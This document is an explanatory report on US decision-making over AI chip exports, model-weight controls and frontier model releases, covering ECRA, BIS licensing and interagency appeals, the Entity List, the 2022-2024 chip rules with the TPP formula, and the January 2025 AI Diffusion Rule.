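# How the United States decides on AI chip exports, model security and frontier AI releases: the president, the agencies and Congress

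## The offices, laws and committees that share the decision

The United States government makes three decisions about advanced artificial intelligence on national security grounds. It decides which AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, companies may export. It also decides how well developers must protect model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Finally, it decides whether and to whom a developer may release a frontier model, one among the most capable at the time.

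Only the decision on chip exports falls under a statute that Congress wrote for that kind of decision, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers all products with both civilian and military uses. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had passed no general law on how private developers must guard their model weights or when they may release a model. Officials have used export law instead. The Commerce Department wrote an export control on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and in June 2026 it used an export-control letter to restrict access to two Anthropic models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also addresses releases. S&P Global (2026) reported that under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

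### What an export license covers

A chip export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A reexport moves the chip from one foreign country to another. American law still applies to reexports, so a server that lawfully went to Malaysia may need a new license to go on to China. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

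A license requirement bars sellers from sending a given item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use, without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls. A license review policy is the standard officials use to judge applications, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. The government can change the policy without changing the requirement, as it did in January 2026 for the H200, an older AI chip from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Sellers to China still needed a license, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

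The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a license. The government lists those it reasonably believes to be involved in, or at significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A listing imposes a license requirement rather than a flat ban, though people often call the list a blacklist. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies under President Biden, most of them for suppliers of the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

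### The statutes

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress authorized the president to control exports of military equipment. After the war Congress kept extending the authority for limited periods, so it had to vote again to continue the controls. In August 2018 it passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense law. ECRA has no expiration date, so presidents no longer need a vote to keep export controls in force.

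BIS carries out ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set license requirements based on the item, its destination and its recipient. For chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power.

The U.S. Code exempts BIS's functions under ECRA from the general federal rules on public notice and comment and on court review of agency action, with exceptions that concern penalty proceedings. BIS can therefore publish a rule that binds companies the same day, and a company that finds the rule arbitrary cannot bring the usual lawsuit against it. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. BIS may still ask for comments, and often does so through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It issued the November 2026 chip rule this way, extending license requirements to five more countries, as Johnson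 (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Congress mostly kept a right to information. Before amending the EAR, the president must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees and explain the reason, but neither committee has to agree. Commerce must also send Congress a report by December 31 of each year on the fiscal year just past. In a letter of July 29, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, was still asking for the 2024 report (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). ECRA also sets a substantive limit that has mattered for chips, which is that the government cannot charge for a license. JD Supra suggests that a 25% tariff on the H200 may be a way for the government to take its announced share of Chinese sales without breaking that ban.

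Two older statutes stand behind ECRA. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate dealings with foreigners. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in 2001, President George W. Bush used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force. In *Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, he declared that unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology was itself an "unusual and extraordinary threat". This arrangement lasted until ECRA replaced it 17 years later.

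The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic industry and lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, support production that defense needs, and demand information from firms. In October 2023, President Biden used this last power in an executive order that required AI developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act does not require a license to release a model, and nobody has used it to create such a requirement.

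### The president and the departments

ECRA gives its authority to the president, who also has the final say in any license dispute. In practice, presidents can step in much earlier by setting the policy that officials follow for every application. For example, Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS issued the matching rule in January 2026 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

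The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates the departments on security policy. Its influence comes from running the meetings at which departments settle policy and preparing what reaches the president; it has no seat on any of the committees that rule on licenses. In January 2019, Trump delegated the job of reviewing the license dispute process to the commerce secretary and told the secretary to coordinate with the other departments through the NSC's process.

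Two offices in Commerce matter for AI. BIS writes the rules, issues the licenses and investigates violations. GAO counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal year 2024, including 218 in Export Administration, which handles licenses and rules, and 247 in Export Enforcement. Export Administration had hardly grown since 2013, while controls on Russia and China multiplied. The other office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models and has no licensing power. At a House hearing in July 2026, a member pressed Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, on whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models before restricting them. Kessler answered that assessment was CAISI's function, S&P Global reported.

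The Departments of State, Energy and Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War) may each review any license application that BIS receives, and can waive that right for types of application they do not want to review. The EAR list each department's concerns by the official reason for a control. Energy looks mainly at nuclear items, Defense at items controlled for national security, regional stability or encryption, and State at a longer list that includes national security and regional stability. The EAR control advanced AI chips mainly for regional stability, so Defense and State have the closest interest in them.

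State also licenses weapons, and Treasury administers sanctions. Defense keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military, known as the 1260H list after the section of law behind it. The list does not bind Commerce. Defense added the Chinese technology company Tencent in January 2025, but by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of 150,000 older AI chips to Tencent, according to license data that Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

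The intelligence agencies advise on licenses but do not vote. BIS considers any available intelligence on the parties to a sale, and the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff send nonvoting members to the dispute committees. The EAR gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency within Defense, the power to approve encryption plans for satellite launches, but not chip exports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies but can only advise private AI developers on how to protect their model weights.

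### One application for 1,000 chips

Suppose an American company wants to ship 1,000 controlled chips to a data-center operator in a country for which the EAR require a license. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set the procedure for such a case, and part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (Bureau of Industry and Security), repeats it with small additions.

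After registering an application, BIS has 9 days to check the paperwork and either settle the matter itself or refer it to State, Defense and Energy. Each department has 10 days to ask for missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation it relies on. A department that has sent no such recommendation after 30 days is treated as having no objection.

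If Defense recommends denial and the other departments recommend approval, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, considers the departments' recommendations and then decides alone. Unless someone appeals, the chair can approve the 1,000 chips over Defense's objection, or even over every department's. ECRA added an exception that lets the committee decide by majority vote on jet engine technology, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". A chip sale qualifies only if officials class the chips in that last category.

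Defense then has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a body of assistant secretaries under a Commerce chair. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must sign the appeal. If Defense loses the committee's vote, the secretary of defense can appeal by letter to the commerce secretary, who chairs the Export Administration Review Board, a body of department heads. The secretary of defense can make a final appeal by letter to the president.

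| Stage | Who decides | How | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS | Settles or refers the application | 9 days | 9 |
| Review | State, Defense, Energy | Each recommends | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | Alone, in most cases | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
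| Export Administration Review Board | Department heads | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | President | Alone | 5 days to appeal, no deadline to decide | 90 |

The periods add up to 90 days, the order's deadline for officials to resolve an application or refer it to the president. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy now each have a vote on the two upper committees. The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which State absorbed in 1999, although the EAR still listed the agency in March 2026. With four voters, a tie is possible, and the 1995 order has no rule for breaking one.

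An application can be pending for much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or agrees to a delay, while officials check the buyer on site, and while Washington seeks assurances from the buyer's government. The company can't sue over a missed deadline, since the order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If BIS intends to deny the license, it must notify the company, which has 20 days to respond and, once the denial is final, 45 days to appeal within Commerce.

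The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, across about 30,500 applications, according to its own figures. That was close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown, but well above the 38 days that Warren's letter gives for 2023. Exporters are unhappy with BIS. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade association for American companies that do business with China, 30% of respondents believed that BIS follows its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, against 47% for the other export control agencies. These companies have an interest in faster approvals, but they had the same interest when they rated the other agencies higher.

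#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The written procedure barely changed between January 2025 and March 2026. The January 2025 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* opens with the same 90-day rule as the text in force on March 1, 2026, and the later text has the deadlines and voting rules of the 1995 order. BIS amended the section once between those dates, on September 30, 2025, and the amendment's page number in the Federal Register falls within a rule on firearms. In August 2026, BIS's own description, *Operating Committee (OC)*, differed from the regulation on one point. It gave 14 days as the average time for the chair's decision, while the regulation makes 14 days the limit.

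Accounts of how licenses are decided in practice conflict. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article from the spring of 2026, cited several unnamed people who said that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. The regulations give Kessler, as under secretary, no defined role until a company appeals, when he decides the appeal. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended a "hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the administration, had already proposed giving the under secretary, instead of the assistant secretary,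 "lead authority" over license disputes between departments, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

Kessler may have sped up export approvals as well as slowed them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, from November 2026, cites three people who said he pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

If the Bloomberg account is right, the procedure has a gap. A case goes to the Operating Committee when the departments disagree, and a department can appeal a decision that goes against it. If BIS simply holds an application, neither step follows. Warren asked in July whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were still meeting regularly.

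The reviewing departments also depend on BIS for information. GAO found that BIS did not give them ready access to everything relevant to an application, which was spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting anyone. BIS answered that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms, but Commerce accepted the recommendation to consult before removing them. For the 1,000 chips, removing a condition could matter as much as the vote, since Defense may have agreed to the sale only because of that condition.

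### The Entity List vote and the is-informed letter

A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the Entity List. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a reprint of the rule as of August 2026, describes the committee's makeup and procedure. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member may propose a name. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a party, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

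So it is easier to get on the list than off it, at least at this level. A department that loses a vote can appeal, as in a license case, to the Advisory Committee, then the Review Board and then the president. The two higher bodies decide by majority, so they can override a single department's veto of a removal. If no majority forms by the deadline, the case moves up a level. A listed company may ask for removal, but it cannot use the ordinary appeal process if the request is refused.

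After a final vote, the change can be published without further review by the departments. But BIS drafts and publishes the amendment, and the chair, who circulates proposals, comes from Commerce. BIS counted 142 additions to the list in 2025. The additions stopped after October 9 of that year, and as of July 2026 the pause was the longest since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. In her letter, Warren cites press reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, and she asks whether the End-User Review Committee still meets regularly. The voting rules do not explain the pause, because the other three permanent members could have outvoted Commerce once a proposal came before them.

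BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company, without publishing anything, by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement covers a named item, buyer or use and takes effect immediately. The End-User Review Committee may choose such a letter instead of a public listing, in which case its chair drafts it for a deputy assistant secretary to sign. BIS can also send one on its own initiative. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that these letters do not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, and that BIS had sent the June letter to Anthropic without an interagency review.

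The is-informed letter thus avoids two checks, because the public does not see it and the other departments need not approve it. This is an advantage to an official who fears that goods will leave before a rule is ready. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, objected at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. The letter only imposes a license requirement, though. If the company applies for a license, the application goes through the ordinary process and the other departments take part in the decision.

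### The committees of Congress

Two committees have the main jurisdiction over export controls. The Senate one is the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which receives advance notice of changes to the EAR and questions nominees for under secretary, as it did Kessler in February 2025. It can also call industry witnesses. Its hearing on export controls on December 3, 2026, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, had a single witness, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang.

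In the House, the Committee on Foreign Affairs has jurisdiction and receives the same notices. License data was its strongest tool in 2026. In November its chairman, Brian Mast, released figures showing that Commerce had approved the sale of 272,000 older AI chips to four Chinese companies by May. A law that Trump signed in 2025 requires BIS to report to both committees every year, without being asked, on license applications involving listed parties. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already request this information.

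The House and Senate armed services committees oversee the Defense Department and write the NDAA. They have no right to advance notice of EAR changes, but ECRA named them among the recipients of a one-time report on how well the license dispute process worked. Their influence comes mainly from the NDAA, because Congress passes it every year and members attach measures that might never get a vote alone. ECRA became law that way, and sponsors of the chip bills pending in December 2026 hoped to do the same.

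The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, created in January 2023, investigates competition with China and publishes recommendations. It can hold hearings and press companies for documents, but it cannot send a bill to the floor. Members who want to write its findings into law must take them to the Foreign Affairs Committee or another committee with jurisdiction.

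## Chip controls from 2018 to 2024: rules written inside the executive branch

In section 1758 of ECRA, passed as part of the defense act for fiscal 2019, Congress ordered controls on new technologies but left the executive branch to choose which ones. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* traces the section to concerns about a companion bill on foreign investment. An early version of that bill would have let the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies also review technology that American companies sent abroad, for instance through joint ventures. Companies objected, and Congress turned to export controls instead.

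Section 1758 requires the departments, with Commerce in the lead, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Commerce must then control their export even if no other country does the same. The public must get notice and a chance to comment, as Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* explains. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence, but it did not use section 1758 for the chip controls four years later.

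### Private letters and a public rule in 2022

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia it would immediately need a license to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. AMD, another American chip designer, reported new restrictions the same week. Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to Fortune (2022).

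The letter to Nvidia was an is-informed letter, a tool that BIS rarely used, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). BIS relied on a rule against sales that carry an unacceptable risk of military use. The public heard about the letter only because Nvidia, as a listed company, had to disclose it to investors. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, as Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* reported. Six weeks later, BIS published a rule that applied the same kind of two-part test to every company.

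The push for wider controls came from the White House. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, recalls a breakfast with Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, two officials working on technology and national security. They told him they were planning something big and would need his help. American officials had long tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should instead keep "as large of a lead as possible". Several former officials credited Chhabra's determination for the new policy. Estevez said he and Chhabra argued all the time but agreed on the direction.

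BIS's Regulatory Policy team wrote the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) attributes the team's being hard to reach for two weeks to this work. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, nuclear weapons design and surveillance of citizens. Together these touch on the usual concerns of the State, Defense and Energy departments, but the published rule does not record what each department asked for.

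The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for advanced AI chips going to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and work by Americans that supports advanced chip production in China. To cover chips made abroad, it used a foreign direct product rule, which extends U.S. controls to foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. This matters because factories outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, make most of the chips that American companies design.

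BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022. The equipment controls took effect that day and the chip controls on October 21, both before the public comment period closed on December 12. BIS said it was not using section 1758 for the equipment because that section includes a notice and comment period and the need was urgent. It instead controlled both the equipment and the chips for "regional stability", a reason that does not require such a period. This choice also meant that the Operating Committee's chair, rather than a majority vote, would decide later disputes over chip licenses.

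The administration also acted without waiting for allies. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* reports that Estevez defended this on national security grounds while talks with them continued. Those allies included the Netherlands, which makes some of the most important chip-making machines.

### The TPP formula and the chips that Nvidia designed around it

In 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that combines operations per second with the size of the numbers the chip works on. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

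Companies complained that they could calculate the first figure in several ways. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS named it total processing performance and gave one formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula has a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so one can usually just multiply the speed on the chip's datasheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results are added.

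Many AI chips can skip certain zeros in a calculation, which can double the speed advertised on their datasheets. BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut.

The most powerful version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without the shortcut. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP because the bit length is half as large. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold.

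Nvidia could still sell chips in China if they stayed below the rule's threshold for interconnect speed, the rate at which data moves between chips. So it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same computing power but slower interconnects.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect, gigabytes per second | License for China under the 2022 rule | License for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
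| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

Thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging results, so a slower interconnect makes the training harder but not impossible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips that rule covered.

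### The 2023 rule

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called "the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips". A TPP of at least 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license. BIS also added a test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 needed a license too. Without this second test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones of the same total computing power.

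BIS let sellers send somewhat weaker data-center chips to China without a license if they notified BIS first and the departments did not object within 25 days. It did not control chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It presumed it would approve sales to most of those countries, unless the buyer or its parent was headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo.

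Rhodium Group's *All In* praised BIS for correcting its thresholds within a year, and noted that the change had cut short AMD's plans for a Chinese version of its chips. Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the lower tier's limits. President Trump himself later made decisions about the H20.

The 2023 rule was scheduled to take effect on November 17, and comments were due on December 18. But on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to its main data-center chips.

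In the 2023 rule, BIS also answered many of the 43 public comments on the first rule. Commenters asked BIS to consult industry before it acted and to give companies more time. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The stockpiling argument is strong, since buyers can stockpile before a comment period ends. But commenters were right that the first rule had problems, which BIS later had to correct. Earlier consultation might not have exposed the interconnect gap, because the companies that knew most about it had strong reason to keep quiet.

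### The December 2024 package

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more foreign-made equipment. A companion rule added 140 parties to the Entity List, and the package restricted 24 more types of chip-making equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

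The interim rule took effect on December 2, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it, although companies had until December 31 to comply with much of it. Comments were first due on January 31, 2025, and BIS later extended the deadline to mid-March. The docket then showed 13 comments. More than a year after issuing its 2023 rules, BIS was still working through the comments on them and planned to answer them all in a later rule.

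By then President Biden had less than two months left in office. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the first Trump administration had also made major changes to chip controls in its last months.

BIS changed the chip rules twice more in January 2025. It added checks to stop chips from being diverted, and it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chips and model weights that it never enforced. The new administration kept the checks, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the chip entry in February. As of December 4, 2026, TPP remains the main test for chips, but BIS has relaxed its policy on the H200 and extended the license requirements to more countries.

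### The reporting duty for AI developers

The chip rules affected AI developers only through the hardware they could buy. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to Commerce if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Both thresholds were to apply until Commerce set new ones.

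A developer would need to use 25,000 H100s for about four months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The order therefore covered very few models at the time.

Developers had to report their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how those weights were protected. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

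The order rested on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from firms, which BIS already used for industry surveys. Supporters argued that the government could not judge what AI meant for defense without knowing what the strongest models could do. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that Congress wrote the act for defense production, not for continuing supervision of commercial software. The act gives the president broad power to collect information, but a one-time survey would have been easier to defend than a permanent duty to report.

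Commerce began requesting information in early 2024, and in September BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no court had ruled on the dispute. As of December 4, 2026, no other duty has replaced it, because the executive order of June 2, 2026 is voluntary for developers.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

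Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, as Executive Order 14110 had called for. Such memorandums give the president's instructions to the departments and do not bind private companies.

Under the memorandum, Commerce's AI Safety Institute became the main contact for AI developers and had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The NSA had to develop a way to test quickly, in classified settings, whether models could help with cyberattacks, and Energy had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The director of national intelligence, with several departments, had to identify the weak points of the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt them. State, Defense and Homeland Security had to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States. Defense and the intelligence agencies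 had to revise how they bought AI and follow a new framework that prohibited some uses.

Trump's order of January 20, 2025 told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. It did not revoke this memorandum by name. Because the order also did not require the adviser to publish the recommendations, it was unclear which of these tasks the agencies still had to perform. In June 2025 the administration changed the AI Safety Institute's name to CAISI.

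### Congress and the resources of BIS

Congress passed a major chip law in these years, the CHIPS Act of August 2022, but it dealt with subsidies. According to GAO, the act provided more than $50 billion over six years for American chip research and production. Biden signed it 17 days before the government sent its letter to Nvidia.

Members of Congress mostly tried to persuade the executive branch on export controls. One member sent BIS a comment on the October 2022 rule, passing on a constituent's complaint that it was too broad and would help foreign competitors. BIS replied in the 2023 rule, alongside its answers to companies, that it shared the concern and wanted the controls to be as focused as possible.

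Others thought the controls were too weak. The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Estevez in February 2023. That September, a group of House Republicans led by the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, asked Estevez to cut off Huawei and SMIC completely, and in December McCaul published a critical review of BIS. In 2024 the committee approved a bill that would have given BIS clear authority over exports of AI models, and the full House passed another that would have covered remote access to controlled chips. The Senate passed neither bill.

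Congress had more direct power over BIS's budget. Palmer (2023), in *‘An Act of War’*, put it at just over $140 million in 2022, about an eighth of the cost of one Patriot air-defense battery. Congress raised the budget to $191 million for 2023 and kept it there for two more years while the controls expanded. Congress provided about $235 million for fiscal 2026.

Palmer also counted roughly 350 agents and officers. GAO's figure of 585 for fiscal 2024 includes every funded position, so the two numbers do not show how much BIS grew. The flat licensing staff is better evidence that the workload had grown faster than the staff.

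The shortage also affected enforcement. In 2024, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year. The wide range is a sign of how little anyone knew about where the chips went.

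More money has not necessarily brought more expertise. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* reported in September 2025 that specialists were leaving Commerce and that tens of thousands of license applications were stuck. BIS's average of 62 days for 2025 suggests a less severe delay, but it would leave out applications still waiting if it covers only completed cases. The Wire China also reported that the administration had gutted the NSC, where the 2022 controls began. A former official compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime without physicists.

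## Model weights: a control written in January 2025 and never enforced

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set worldwide limits on AI chips and created the first American export control on model weights. The weight control complemented the chip limits, because a foreign government that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to steal a finished one. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) traced the rule to a broad interagency process and predicted that the concerns behind it would also matter to Trump's officials.

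The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the delay by citing ECRA, which calls for transparent and predictable rules. The delay also meant that the next administration would decide whether companies had to comply.

### Country tiers and chip allocations

BIS required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Commentators sorted the countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restriction. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not get the chips, and most other countries could buy them up to a limit.

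That limit was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its limit, and then deny them. A country could raise its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, did not count toward the limit.

Large data-center operators could have avoided the country limits by getting BIS's approval in advance. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), an American cloud company with worldwide approval and one million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined, with at most 70,000 in any other single country. The government would have had a say in where American companies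 built their data centers, as well as in who bought their chips.

### Classification 4E091

BIS gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. It created 4E091 for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

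The law firm Perkins Coie explains that BIS chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can only test a model's abilities afterward. The proxy is rough because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. As methods improve, a fixed threshold therefore misses more of the dangerous models.

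The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced on American chips. BIS applied it to models trained in foreign data centers whose main equipment fell under U.S. chip controls, and also addressed foreign weights modified through further training. A company in India that trained a large closed model on H100s might have needed an American license to send the weights to a partner in Vietnam.

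American and allied companies could send their own weights to most countries without a license. For instance, Google could have put a controlled model in a data center in Brazil if it met the security conditions, but not in China. The control covered the transfer of weights, so unlike Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it did not restrict foreign customers' use of a hosted model.

BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. At the time, Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under the threshold. The second exemption would have narrowed the control as open models improved, and BIS's announcement did not limit the comparison to American models. A Chinese company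 could therefore have freed some American closed models from the control by publishing a stronger open-weight model. This makes sense if the purpose is to deny adversaries a capability, since they would already have it.

A supplement to the EAR set the security conditions for data centers. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the text, which was still in the regulations in August 2026. Operators seeking advance approval needed a track record or a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security. According to Coalfire, which sells such assessments, they also had to meet the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, and have an outside assessor attest to this every year. BIS postponed three of the supplement's paragraphs to January 15, 2026.

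### From non-enforcement to rescission

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push countries to buy Chinese technology instead. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission objected to second-tier status for EU members. Only 10 of the 27 were among the 18 favored allies, although the EU is a single market.

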